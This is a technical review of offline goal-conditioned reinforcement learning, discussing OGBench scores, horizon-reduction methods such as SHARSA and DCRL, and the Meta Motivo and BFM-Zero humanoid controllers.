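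Park and colleagues expect this kind of optimism in every algorithm that scores only states, including HIQL and GCIVL. CRL should be less affected because its critic learns from how often each outcome occurred, and it does have the best score in the ant version. Despite this expectation, GCIVL has the best score in the point version, and in the ant maze it does better with teleporters (39%) than in the large maze without them (16%). Teleporters also help by shortening routes, and an agent that ignores the risk still gets a good exit two times out of three. The success rate depends on luck and ordinary navigation as well as judgement about risk, so the test is better at exposing QRL's flaw than at ranking the other algorithms.

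Randomness in the data remains a research problem. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method on OGBench environments whose data are unpredictable, because either the environment is random or the recorded agent behaved erratically.

### Buttons and cubes

On the 3×3 puzzle, GCIQL scores 95% and HIQL 12%. HIQL gets its values from GCIVL, which scores only 6% there, so it has little to guide its choice of subgoals. GCIQL probably does better mainly because its critic evaluates individual actions, and a slightly different movement of the arm can press a different button or none.

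With camera images the order reverses, and HIQL scores 73% while GCIQL scores 1%, so the earlier result doesn't show that subgoals are unsuitable for puzzles. Park and colleagues suspect the cause is how HIQL represents subgoals. When it learns from images, HIQL also adjusts this representation using the policy's training signal, which didn't help when it learned from positions and speeds.

GCIQL's score falls to 26% on the 4×4 board and 12% on the 4×6 board. Park and colleagues included these boards to test generalisation, and the 2024 algorithms mostly failed.

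Cubes show a similar decline. GCIQL scores 68% with one cube, 40% with two, 3% with three and 0% with four. If the only difficulty were repeating a 68% success for each cube, the scores for two, three and four cubes would be about 46%, 31% and 21%. The two-cube score is close to this, but the others are far lower, so something else goes wrong with three or more cubes. One possible cause is the number of arrangements. If each cube could be in 20 places, there would be 20 arrangements of one cube, 8,000 of three and 160,000 of four, including those where cubes overlap. The agent has to learn that picking up the red cube works the same way wherever the others are.

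The zeros for four cubes apply only to agents that receive exact positions. When agents receive images instead, HIQL scores 14% and plain imitation scores 8%. Since the score is an average over five goals, HIQL could reach 14% by solving one goal 70% of the time and never solving the other four.

### Multistep distances

The algorithms from 2024 either make long chains of small updates, whose errors accumulate, or learn from whole trajectories and are poor at stitching parts of different trajectories together. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations as *Scaling Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multistep Quasimetric Distances*.

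Their method picks a waypoint w that the recorded agent reached k steps after state s. When the outcome of each action is certain and distances are in steps, the update is

distance from s to g ← k + distance from w to g

With k = 1, this is ordinary temporal-difference learning. Larger values shorten the chain, so a goal 1,000 steps away takes about 20 links if the jumps average 50 steps. The method draws k at random and sometimes sets it to 1. As in QRL, the architecture enforces the triangle inequality, which lets the method combine routes from different trajectories.

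However, k counts the steps the recorded agent took, including its detours. If the agent wandered for 80 steps to reach a waypoint 30 steps away, the target is 50 steps too long. The triangle inequality can correct this, but only if other recordings cover the shorter way. Zheng and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the recorded behaviour. The proof applies to a table of states in which the data include every action, and it doesn't show that the policy takes the shortest route.

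In their experiments, the method outperformed earlier offline algorithms on simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps, including some with camera images. They also built an ant maze 50% larger than any in OGBench. In the stitch datasets, the test routes were up to ten times longer than the recorded ones. On a real robot arm, the method learned from unlabelled images and combined several manipulation steps that it had seen only separately. According to Zheng and colleagues, no earlier offline goal-conditioned method trained end to end had done this on that robot setup. The robot result matters because OGBench is entirely simulated.

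### Halving the route

*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) shortens the chain further. If a state's value is γ raised to the number of steps to the goal, the value of a route is the product of the values of its two parts. With γ = 0.99, parts of 40 and 60 steps have values of 0.67 and 0.55, and their product is 0.37, the value of a 100-step route.

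The DCRL algorithm splits a recorded route in the middle, then splits each half, and so on down to single steps. It trains on the shortest pieces first and works upwards. A route of 1,024 steps takes 10 levels, whereas one-step updates would need a chain of about 1,000 updates. Splitting gives only the lengths of recorded routes, so DCRL adds a second training signal to find shorter ones across trajectories. DCRL averaged 68% over ten OGBench tasks, which fell to 39% without the recursive splitting and to 45% without the second signal.

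DCRL scored 73% on the 4×4 puzzle and 87% on Scene, compared with the best 2024 scores of 26% and 51%. It had the best average of the 13 methods compared on the ten tasks, but the highest score on only these two. CRL did better in the large ant maze (85% to 60%), and implicit Q-learning did better with two cubes (64% to 54%). The comparison left out HIQL, which scored 91% in the large ant maze in 2024. DCRL also assumes that nothing happens by chance, because average values don't generally multiply in this way, and none of the ten tasks tests this assumption with teleporters.

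Scores from different papers are hard to compare. QRL scored 86% in the large point maze in Park and colleagues' tests but 7% in Jeon and Lee's. That gap is larger than most claimed improvements, so a new method's lead over other methods tested in the same study is better evidence than its lead over a score taken from another paper.

### Stitching in 2026

The giant stitch datasets remain hard. The best scores in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are 9% with the ant and 35% with the humanoid, compared with 2% and 3% in 2024. With the ant, one method in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reached one of the five goals 54% of the time, which by itself gives an average of about 11% across all five. On the medium ant maze's stitch dataset, HIQL's 93% was higher than the 78% that *MSPR* reports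 for its own newer method.

Some recent methods plan a path before acting. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into data in small steps, generates short overlapping pieces of trajectory, and a controller follows the joined path. *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied why the joins fail. Where two corridors lead onwards, one piece may enter the upper corridor and the next may continue from the lower one. Each piece is plausible, but the joined path goes through a wall.

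If each piece picked one of two corridors independently, neighbours would agree half the time. A path of eight pieces has seven joins, so all of them would match only once in 128 attempts. Real planners do better because each piece takes its neighbours into account. Zhang and colleagues start neighbouring pieces from partly shared noise. In their simplified model, noise with a correlation of χ makes two neighbours agree with probability

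1/2 + arcsin(χ) / π

A correlation of 0.5 raises the chance from 50% to 67%. The model needs no retraining, because the noise for each piece, taken alone, has the same distribution as before. On OGBench's long stitch tasks, shared noise consistently outperformed independent noise and took almost the same computing time.

Some recent OGBench scores come from a version of the benchmark that fixes one goal and labels the data with a reward for it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) reports a 14% higher average success rate than the strongest competitor on 100 such tasks, and *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) uses the same version. An agent trained this way learns to reach one goal, so its scores are little evidence of whether it could reach any other.

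### Scripted data and five fixed goals

The agents learn without rewards, but the maze data come from a robot that could already walk. Park and colleagues trained its walking policy with soft actor-critic, a reward-based algorithm, and steered it between waypoints. The agent therefore must learn where to go and how to reproduce a gait, but does not have to discover one. For the manipulation tasks, a script generated the data by picking up cubes and pressing buttons.

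On the single-cube task, adding the right amount of noise to the scripted expert's actions gave a success rate of 99%, compared with 6% without noise. Without noise, the recordings contain no examples of the arm going slightly off course or recovering. Park and colleagues conclude that data collection may need to prioritise variety over skill, but the noise level can't be adjusted in recordings of people or working robots.

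Testing on five goals is a clear improvement on testing on one. GCIQL beat QRL by 64% to 37% in the large ant maze of D4RL, an older benchmark with a single start and goal. On OGBench's version, QRL won by 75% to 34%. The two benchmarks also use different recordings, so the number of goals may not explain the whole reversal.

Five pairs are a tiny sample of all possible start and goal states, and an average score can hide failure on most of them. In Jeon and Lee's tests with a larger dataset, implicit Q-learning scored 20% on the 4×5 puzzle by solving the first goal every time and never solving the other four. Researchers also adjust settings for each environment. Zheng and colleagues tune how closely the policy follows recorded actions, and Jeon and Lee choose between two ways of turning values into actions. If researchers made these choices using scores on the same five goals, the agent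 would benefit from information about those goals that it wouldn't have about a new one.

The goal in each maze includes the robot's full posture, but success depends only on its x-y position. An ant that arrives upside down still succeeds, so these scores don't measure whether an agent can reach a particular pose.

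## Offline learning from a billion transitions

The algorithms in the previous section mostly failed on OGBench's hardest tasks, but they usually learned from only 1 to 5 million transitions, each a record of a state, an action and the next state. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion transitions for each of four hard tasks, again without reward labels, to test whether more data would help. The extra data helped some standard algorithms in a maze but did little for them on the other tasks. It helped much more when the algorithm treated a long route as fewer, longer steps.

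### Four hard tasks

In the first task, a robot arm rearranges eight cubes, twice as many as in any OGBench task. The other three tasks, the 4×5 and 4×6 light puzzles and the giant humanoid maze, come from OGBench. Scripts generated the data without access to the test goals. The arm put random cubes in random places or pressed random buttons, and the humanoid, which could already walk, moved toward random positions. A billion transitions of arm data contain about 10 million separate actions, such as moving a cube or pressing a button.

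Park and colleagues first tested four standard algorithms, training each with four random seeds:

- Flow behavioural cloning imitates the recorded actions. It turns random noise into an action in small steps, which lets it represent several different ways of acting in the same state.
- Implicit Q-learning and contrastive reinforcement learning work as they do on OGBench.
- SAC+BC is soft actor-critic with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions.

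None of the four methods solved all four tasks. With eight cubes, every method scored 0% at every dataset size. On the 4×5 puzzle, SAC+BC scored 17% with a million transitions and 16% with a billion. Implicit Q-learning levelled off at about 20% because it learned to reach only one of the five test goals.

The exception was contrastive learning in the humanoid maze, which rose from 40% with a million transitions to 84% with 10 million. With 100 million it averaged 76%, but the four training runs varied so much that one probably failed almost completely.

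The algorithms did much better on easier versions of the tasks, with two cubes or a 4×4 puzzle, and generally improved with more data. A programming error or badly designed scripts are therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

Larger networks didn't solve the problem either. The researchers trained SAC+BC with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, which took eight days per run. Performance improved on some tasks but often levelled off and sometimes fell. They also tried Transformers, ten critics instead of two, lower learning rates, larger batches and five times as much training. Some of these changes helped, most often in the maze, but none worked on all the tasks.

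These tests do not show whether larger contrastive networks would do better. In online experiments by Wang and colleagues, contrastive agents improved as their networks got deeper, while temporal-difference algorithms such as soft actor-critic did not.

### How a critic's errors add up

Park and colleagues blame the horizon for the poor scaling. A temporal-difference critic learns from its own estimates, so an error in one state's value can spread to the values of all earlier states. Next-token prediction in language models doesn't have this problem because the target is the actual next token.

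They tested this explanation on a simulated combination lock. The lock is a row of states with two possible actions in each. The right action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end, so the correct value of a state is minus the number of steps left. The states' labels and the right actions are random, so the agent has to memorise the whole combination.

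With 4,096 states, information about the goal takes about 4,096 one-step updates to reach the start, but only 64 updates if each one spans 64 steps. If each update adds an error of 0.1 steps in the same direction, the estimate at the start is off by about 410 steps with one-step updates and by 6.4 steps with 64-step updates.

Errors in the agent's value estimates also matter most at the start. A wrong action in the first state wastes only one step, so its true value is just 1 lower than that of the right action. A small difference between the errors in the two estimates can therefore make the agent rank the wrong action higher.

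The researchers trained both versions on locks with 256 to 4,096 states and measured two kinds of error. The temporal-difference error is the gap between the critic's estimate and its training target, and the Q error is the gap between the estimate and the true value. The two versions had similar temporal-difference errors, but the one-step version had much larger Q errors, which grew with distance from the goal. Its success rate also fell faster as the lock got longer. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that a critic's values are right. Larger networks and slower learning made little or no difference.

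The success rates make the 64-step version look better than it is, though, because its training data consist of runs of 64 right actions or 64 wrong ones. In the first state, the wrong action looks 64 steps worse than the right one instead of one, so the right action is easier to pick. The Q errors are better evidence that errors accumulate.

The experiment doesn't prove that one-step learning can never work. Seohong Park's blog post *Q-learning is not yet scalable* describes the accumulation of errors as a fundamental limitation of temporal-difference learning. But Park is still "highly optimistic" about the wider field of learning from data that other policies collected, and wrote the post to encourage work on better algorithms.

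### Shorter horizons for the critic and the policy

An n-step return shortens the critic's horizon. The training target adds up n recorded rewards before it uses the critic's own estimate:

target = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · Q(sₙ, a′, g)

Here sₙ is the state the recorded agent reached after n steps, a′ is the action the current policy would take there, and g is the goal. The algorithm computes the rewards itself by checking whether each recorded state matches the goal. Park and colleagues set n to 50 for the cubes and the maze and to 25 for the puzzles. With n = 50, a route of 3,000 steps takes 60 updates instead of 3,000.

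Long horizons also make the policy harder to learn. Even with a perfect critic, the policy must learn the best action for every combination of state and goal. The best first step towards the far end of a maze depends on the layout of the whole maze. A hierarchical policy, such as HIQL's, makes this easier by first choosing a subgoal n steps ahead, because the best step towards a point just ahead depends only on what is nearby.

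SHARSA, the method that Park and colleagues propose, shortens both horizons. It works as follows.

1. A high-level policy learns by imitation to propose subgoals. Its training examples are the states that the recorded agent reached n steps later on its way to a goal.
2. A low-level policy learns to imitate the recorded actions that led to each subgoal.
3. A high-level critic learns how good each subgoal is for reaching the final goal. It uses n-step returns and averages over what the recorded agent did next, without trying to pick out the best option.
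4. When the agent acts, the high-level policy proposes 32 subgoals, the critic picks the best one, and the low-level policy chooses an action to reach it.

A variant called double SHARSA also samples 32 low-level actions and uses a second critic to choose between them.

SHARSA improves on random recordings through its fourth step. The puzzle recordings contain roughly one button press per 100 steps, so a subgoal 25 steps ahead often shows the arm on its way to a button. If each proposal on the 4×5 board headed for one of the 20 buttons at random, the chance that at least one of 32 proposals headed for a particular button would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. The order of the presses doesn't matter in this puzzle, so several buttons are often equally useful.

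Choosing from samples also avoids a problem with discrete states. Many algorithms improve a policy by adjusting its output slightly toward what the critic rates higher, but a light is either on or off, so a slight adjustment is meaningless. When the researchers replaced the sampling with methods of this kind, performance fell, especially on the puzzles. Replacing the averaging critic with implicit Q-learning, which favours the better outcomes in the data, did not improve performance.

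### Scores and scaling

These are the success rates, in per cent, after training on a billion transitions for the cube and puzzle tasks and 100 million for the maze tasks.

| Method | Shortened horizon | Eight cubes | 4×5 puzzle | 4×6 puzzle | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow behavioural cloning | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Implicit Q-learning | none | 0 | 19 | 12 | 17 |
| Contrastive learning | none | 0 | 19 | 12 | 76 |
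| SAC+BC | none | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| SAC+BC with n-step returns | critic's | 0 | 71 | 36 | 91 |
| Hierarchical behavioural cloning | policy's | 27 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| HIQL | policy's | 22 | 10 | 10 | 76 |
| SHARSA | both | 21 | 96 | 71 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | both | 16 | 98 | 72 | 68 |

The clearest evidence that the critic's horizon matters comes from comparing the two versions of SAC+BC. With networks of the same size, n-step returns raised the score from 16% to 71% on the 4×5 puzzle and from 36% to 91% in the maze. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers tuned the strength of the imitation penalty separately for each version. An n-step target also relies on the critic's rating of an untested action only once every n steps, which could itself reduce errors. This can't explain the combination lock results, because the data there cover both actions in every state,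 but it could explain some of the gains on the robot tasks.

For the cubes, the policy's horizon seems to matter more. N-step returns left the score at 0%, while a hierarchical policy without a critic raised it to 27%. SHARSA scored slightly lower with a billion transitions, so its critic doesn't seem to have helped there.

Accumulated errors can't be the only obstacle, because contrastive learning never trains its critic on the critic's own estimates, yet it reached only one of the five goals on the 4×5 puzzle. Its critic estimates where the recorded behaviour leads, and in this dataset that behaviour is pressing buttons at random. Eight cubes also have far more possible arrangements than two, so the standard algorithms may fail on the eight-cube task partly because of the number of combinations, not only the length of the task.

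The next table gives some of the scores at each dataset size.

| Method and task | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC, 4×5 puzzle | 17 | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| SAC+BC with n-step returns, 4×5 puzzle | 0 | 40 | 71 | 71 |
| SHARSA, 4×5 puzzle | 0 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| SHARSA, 4×6 puzzle | 0 | 57 | 64 | 71 |
| SHARSA, eight cubes | 0 | 16 | 36 | 21 |

On the 4×5 puzzle, plain SAC+BC looks like the best of the three methods with a million transitions but is the worst with 10 million. This reversal supports Park and colleagues' argument that researchers should test offline algorithms on much larger datasets. However, they tuned each method's settings on the billion-transition data and reused them on the smaller datasets. The scores at a million might be higher with settings chosen for that size, so the curves may exaggerate the benefit of more data.

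More data did not always help. SHARSA's score with eight cubes fell from 36% to 21% between 100 million and a billion transitions, mainly because it stopped reaching two of the goals. The amount of training may be part of the reason, since each run made 5 million updates with 1,024 examples each, which is about 50 passes through 100 million transitions but only 5 through a billion. More data also made no difference on the fifth goal of the 4×6 puzzle, where every method scored 0% at every dataset size.

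### What the ideal conditions leave open

Park and colleagues made the conditions favourable to test whether the algorithms could plan over long horizons without other obstacles. The agents received exact positions instead of images, and oracle goal features that specify only what matters for the task. With cubes, for example, the goal gives the cubes' positions and leaves out the arm's posture. These conditions make the failures more convincing, because missing data or poor vision can't easily explain them. However, the successes are weaker evidence of general skill, since someone had already decided which features of a goal were relevant.

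The researchers also removed some test goals that might have required generalisation beyond the data. They name only one, swapping two cubes, which they left out of the easier two-cube test. Removing such goals is reasonable in a study of scaling, but an agent with a general ability to rearrange cubes should be able to swap two of them.

How much generalisation a test requires depends on the amount of training data as well as the goals. The 4×5 board has about a million possible light patterns. A billion transitions contain about 10 million button presses, or roughly ten for each pattern, so an agent trained on them has probably seen most of the patterns it meets in the test. Ten million transitions contain only about 100,000 presses, which can cover at most about a tenth of the patterns. SHARSA still scored 95% with this smaller dataset, so it must have learned something about the buttons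 that carries over to patterns it had never seen. This is better evidence of generalisation than its result with a billion transitions.

Even that evidence is limited to one board and five test goals. The researchers trained a separate agent for each task, so the study doesn't test whether one agent can learn several kinds of task from a larger, more varied dataset. It also doesn't show that a billion transitions from real robots would help as much. Real recordings would probably cover the possible situations less evenly than a script that chooses cubes and buttons at random.

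### Splitting routes instead of shortening them

N-step returns divide the number of updates by n, so the chain of updates still grows in proportion to the length of the route. A larger n shortens the chain further, but makes the estimates noisier and more dependent on what the recorded agent did. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) tries to slow this growth. Like DCRL, it splits a recorded route in two and multiplies the values of the parts. If the split always falls in the middle, a route of 4,096 steps takes 12 levels of updates, compared with 64 for 64-step returns.

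In practice, *Transitive RL* picks split points at random from the same recorded trajectory and gives more weight to those with a higher estimated value. If it considered every state in the dataset, it could favor the state whose value the critic overestimates most. It also gives short routes more weight in training, since the values of long routes depend on them. On long tasks, including some with billion-transition datasets, it did better than earlier offline goal-conditioned algorithms.

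*Transitive RL* trains on short and long routes in no particular order, so a long route's value can depend on shorter ones that the critic hasn't learned yet. Jeon and Lee's DCRL avoids this by starting with the shortest routes. On the five hardest long OGBench tasks in their tests, it averaged 64%, compared with 55% for the best earlier method. The methods it outperformed included hierarchical ones. A hierarchical policy still looks important for the eight cubes, where every method without one scored 0% in Park and colleagues' study.

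### Predicting the future instead of replaying it

Another weakness of multistep returns is that they include the effects of the recorded agent's mistakes in the value estimates. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) gives a small grid example in which one penalty on a recorded path lowers the estimated value of nearby states, so the agent avoids the best first move.

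Chung and colleagues measured the benefit of a shorter chain by comparing an algorithm that used multistep returns from the recordings with a one-step algorithm. On 50 standard OGBench tasks, the multistep algorithm scored 52% and the one-step algorithm scored 35%. On 25 tasks with very noisy recordings, both scored 23%. The multistep algorithm probably lost its advantage because the recorded agent's mistakes made the longer returns misleading.

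Their solution, the universal horizon model, predicts what the current policy would do instead of relying on what the recorded agent did. It takes a state, an action and a number of steps n, and generates a state that the policy might reach n steps later in a single prediction. Ordinary models predict one step at a time, so predicting 50 steps ahead takes 50 predictions in a row, each building on the errors of the previous ones.

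The model learns one-step predictions from the recordings. For longer jumps, it learns to match its prediction from the current state to its own prediction from the next state, with one step fewer to go. This moves part of the chain of estimates from the critic into the model. To limit the resulting errors, Chung and colleagues gradually lengthen the jumps during training, up to a maximum length.

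On the noisy tasks, the model raised the average score from 23% to 39%. It also had the best average on 25 long tasks with 10 million transitions, scoring 22% compared with 13% for multistep returns from the recordings. In the giant humanoid maze, however, the model scored 10% and the recorded returns 46%. Chung and colleagues suggest that a body as complex as the humanoid's is still too hard to model accurately.

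Chung and colleagues used the version of OGBench that rewards reaching one fixed goal, so these results don't show whether an agent can learn to reach arbitrary goals from unlabelled data. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* uses the same version, as does *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026), another attempt to make long-range value estimates more accurate. In this version, an average over five goals combines the scores of five separately trained agents.

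However, a reward for the test goal doesn't necessarily make a task easier. With 10 million transitions, the universal horizon model scored 16% on the 4×5 puzzle, whereas SHARSA scored 95% without a reward for any particular goal. The two studies used different networks and amounts of training, so this isn't a fair comparison of the algorithms. But SHARSA could also treat any recorded state as a goal, which gave it far more to learn from than a single fixed goal would have.

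## Meta Motivo: one humanoid controller for many rewards, poses and motions

A goal-conditioned agent can only take goals as instructions, but many tasks, such as walking backwards at a steady speed, have no single goal state. In April 2025, Tirinzoni and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published Meta Motivo, a controller for a simulated human body. It accepts rewards and recorded motions as well as poses, and needs no further training for a new task. It builds on forward-backward (FB) representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021.

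### How a code can represent a reward

Storing a separate successor measure for every policy is infeasible, so FB representations compress them all into two networks. The forward network, F, takes a state, an action and a code z. The backward network, B, takes only a state. Each outputs a list of numbers as long as z, which has 256 numbers in Meta Motivo. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives an estimate of the successor measure for the policy that follows z:

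M(x | s, a) ≈ (F(s, a, z) · B(x)) ρ(x)

where ρ(x) is how often state x occurs in the training data. The policy's value for a reward r is the sum of M(x | s, a) · r(x) over all states, and F doesn't depend on x, so

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · [ Σₓ ρ(x) r(x) B(x) ]

The part in square brackets depends only on the reward. The method uses it as the code z and trains the policy for each z to choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. The policy for a reward's code therefore already maximises the estimated value of that reward.

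Suppose the lists have two numbers each. Half of the stored states show the body standing, with B = (1, 0), and half show it crouching, with B = (0, 1). A reward of 1 for standing and 0 for crouching gives z = (0.5, 0). If F is (8, 2) for one action and (3, 7) for another, their values are 4 and 1.5, so the policy picks the first. With a discount factor of 0.8, the discounted weights of all future steps add up to 5. Standing would therefore account for 4 of that total after the first action and 1.5 after the second.

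F and B learn by temporal differences, from this loss:

loss = E[ (F(s, a, z) · B(x) − γ F(s′, a′, z) · B(x))² ] − 2 E[ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ]

E is an average over stored data, x is a randomly chosen state, s′ is the state that followed s, and a′ is the action the policy would take in s′. The first part moves the estimate for x towards γ times the estimate from one step later. The second part raises the estimate for the state that came next. Without this second part, the networks could minimise the loss by outputting zero for everything.

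### Three kinds of prompt

| Prompt | Code | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | z = (1/n) Σᵢ r(sᵢ) B(sᵢ) | A formula that scores n stored states |
| Pose | z = B(g) | One body position g, with all speeds set to zero |
| Motion | z = (1/n) Σᵢ B(sᵢ) | A clip of n frames, without actions |

The pose and motion formulas are special cases of the reward formula. A pose corresponds to a reward at a single state, and a motion corresponds to an equal reward at every frame of the clip. The size of the reward doesn't matter, because multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. The motion formula averages over the frames and ignores their order, so following a motion in time requires a sequence of codes, each calculated from the next few frames.

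Users can also combine tasks by combining their codes, which isn't possible with goal values. To have the controller seek one goal and avoid another, the user subtracts the second goal's code from the first's, and the controller runs a policy trained for the resulting code.

A reward prompt takes about 12 seconds, of which 7 are spent scoring stored states, 3 calculating the code and 2 running a ten-second episode of movement. B receives only states, so if a reward formula also penalises jerky motor commands, the code leaves out that penalty.

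### Why plain FB fails on a humanoid

FB would find the best policy for any reward if its code were infinitely long and its data covered every state, but a real code is finite and a humanoid's own experience covers very few states. Plain FB explores only by adding random noise to each of the simulated body's 69 controls. When Tirinzoni and colleagues trained it this way, it learned roughly how to stand up but not how to stay standing. It scored 10% of the single-task agents' result on rewards and reached none of the test poses.

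The loss doesn't favour useful behaviour, and FB models tend to collapse to a few policies. Poor data probably make this worse, since an agent that mostly lies on the floor mainly learns to predict that. A diversity objective didn't help either. METRA's agent fell over and lay still in different positions.

### Steering with 29 hours of human motion

The researchers' solution is FB-CPR (forward-backward representations with conditional policy regularisation). It uses 8,902 unlabelled motion-capture recordings, about 29 hours, of people walking, dancing, greeting each other and doing household activities. The researchers removed recordings in which people interacted with objects.

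1. The algorithm averages B over a piece of a recording to get its code.
2. The policy acts in the simulator under a mixture of codes. Some come from recordings, some from states the agent has visited, and some are random.
3. A discriminator network receives a state and a code. It estimates the probability, D, that the state comes from the recording with that code and not from the policy.
4. The policy gets a reward of log(D / (1 − D)) for each state. This is 2.2 if the discriminator is 90% sure that the state is from the recording, 0 if it can't tell, and −2.2 if it is 90% sure that the state is from the policy.
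5. A second critic learns to predict the total of these rewards. The actor maximises F(s, a, z) · z plus a weighted share of this critic's estimate.

The discriminator needs the code to check that the policy performs the right motion. Without it, a policy could get the top score by walking well when the code represented a dance. When the researchers removed the discriminator's access to the code, the agent became worse at following motions but stayed about as good at maximising rewards.

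The agent's performance depends on more than imitation. Removing F(s, a, z) · z from the actor's objective, leaving only imitation, lowered performance on both rewards and motions. Training only on codes from recordings also lowered performance on rewards, without improving imitation.

The recordings also help with exploration, because 80% of training episodes start from a recorded pose and the rest from a fall. An agent that starts in the middle of a cartwheel doesn't have to discover how to get there. Practice in the simulator also seems to matter. An offline FB agent trained on all 30 million transitions that an FB-CPR agent collected did much worse, although it also lacked the discriminator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice.

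### Scores against single-task agents

Tirinzoni and colleagues tested the controller on 45 rewards, 50 poses and 990 recordings kept out of training. For comparison, they used TD3, a standard temporal-difference algorithm, to train a separate agent for each reward and pose, and they trained separate imitation agents for individual motions. The percentages in brackets in this table compare the controller with the best single-task agents, averaged over tasks.

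| Test | Single-task agents | FB-CPR, 25 million parameters | FB-CPR, 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards: average return | 250 | 152 (61%) | 180 (72%) |
| Poses: average closeness, up to 1 | 0.98 | 0.68 (69%) | 0.82 (84%) |
| Poses: reached at least once | 98% | 48% (48%) | 66% (67%) |
| New motions: followed throughout | 94% | 83% (88%) | 84% (89%) |
| New motions: distance from recording (lower is better) | 1.09 | 1.39 (80%) | 1.13 (96%) |

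The paper's headline result is that the smaller controller reached 73.4% of the single-task agents' performance. This figure averages the five percentages in the table and two more for motions in the training data. Four of the seven measure imitation, which the controller does best, so giving rewards, poses and motions equal weight lowers the figure to about 68%. The same calculation gives about 80% for the larger controller, whose networks use residual connections and layer normalisation, like those of the deep contrastive agents.

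The controller followed new recordings as reliably as the ones it had trained on, so it hasn't simply memorised its training recordings. But the new recordings come from the same collections, and 38 of the 50 test poses come from training recordings, so the pose test mostly measures whether the controller can reach poses from its training data.

On reward tasks, the smaller controller did well at everyday movements, reaching 89% of the single-task score for standing and 87% for upright walking and running. It reached 40% for rotating the body, 38% for jumping and 16% for a handstand. Some gaps don't show in the averages. In one face-down crawling position, it reached 90% for staying still but 8% for moving forward at speed.

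A goal-conditioned agent that practised on poses from the same recordings reached 44% of the test poses and followed 91% of the new motions. An FB code therefore has no clear advantage over giving the agent its goal directly for poses and motions alone, but it has the advantage of letting the same policy also accept rewards. A planning algorithm with access to the exact simulator scored 18% higher on rewards than the smaller controller, but it took at least half an hour to plan each ten-second episode.

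### What vague rewards leave open

The return measures how well a movement satisfies a reward formula, which may not match what a person had in mind. Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore showed 50 people pairs of videos, one of FB-CPR and one of the TD3 agent trained for the same task. Without knowing which was which, the raters judged whether each agent had done the task and which one moved more like a human.

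In the reward tasks, raters found FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. For poses, the figures were 69% and 6%. The raters also judged them about equally successful at the reward tasks, although TD3 had collected far more reward. Much of TD3's extra reward evidently came from differences that people didn't consider part of the task.

For example, one reward for running is 1 whenever the body's horizontal speed is above about 1.4 metres per second, and 0 otherwise. Any way of moving fast enough satisfies this formula, and TD3 found completely unnatural ones. FB-CPR moved forward like a person, probably because most of the running in the recordings is forward.

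Another test rewarded standing with the right ankle above a certain height, using a lower and a higher threshold. Lifting the foot very high would satisfy both, but FB-CPR lifted it less for the lower one, probably because the code is an average over stored states, in which small lifts are more common than large ones.

The recordings thus determine the parts of the behavior that the reward doesn't specify. This is convenient when the user wants the usual human way of doing something, but anyone who wants the humanoid to run backwards has to specify it. It also makes the 61% score harder to interpret, since the humanoid loses some reward by moving naturally and some by failing at the task.

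TD3 was trained without the recordings, so the ratings don't show that reward-free training produces more natural movement than training with rewards. A single-task agent trained with the same discriminator would be a fairer comparison, and it might look just as human while collecting more reward.

### Beyond the recordings

The controller performs poorly on tasks far from its motion data, particularly movements on the ground. It never reached the push-up pose or either of the two handstand poses, and its falls and some of its standing can look unnatural. When the researchers ran it with random codes, most of the movements didn't closely match any recording. It has therefore learned movements beyond those in the recordings, though they aren't necessarily useful.

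The controller observes only the state of its own body, measured relative to its position and heading, so it also can't handle objects, find its way around a room or go to a place the user chooses.

### BFM-Zero: the same prompts on a real robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints. The team includes several of Meta Motivo's developers. They still trained the controller in simulation, using 40 recordings totalling about 2.4 hours.

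A policy that works in one simulator can fail on a robot whose joints, weight and grip are slightly different, so the researchers varied the body's mass and friction during training, added sensor noise and pushed the simulated robot. The policy received only what the real robot's sensors can measure and a short history, while the critics used the simulator's full information.

The researchers also added a critic for six penalties, including ones for straining the joints, changing commands abruptly and letting the feet slip. These are hand-written rewards, although none describes a task. Removing them made the real robot highly unstable, but simulator scores alone would have favoured the version without them, because most scores barely changed and some even improved.

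In simulation, the version for the real robot was 2% worse at following motions, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse on 24 rewards than an idealised version with full information and no random variation. Performance on rewards may have dropped most because their codes depend on which stored states the algorithm happens to sample. When the reward was for standing still, a few samples produced codes that performed very badly. On the robot, different samples for one arm-raising reward produced several ways of doing the movement, which the researchers present as useful variety.

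The choice of data for calculating the code also matters, and the best choice depends on the reward. States from human recordings gave better results for walking in various directions, while the agent's own experience worked better for crouching and turning on the spot.

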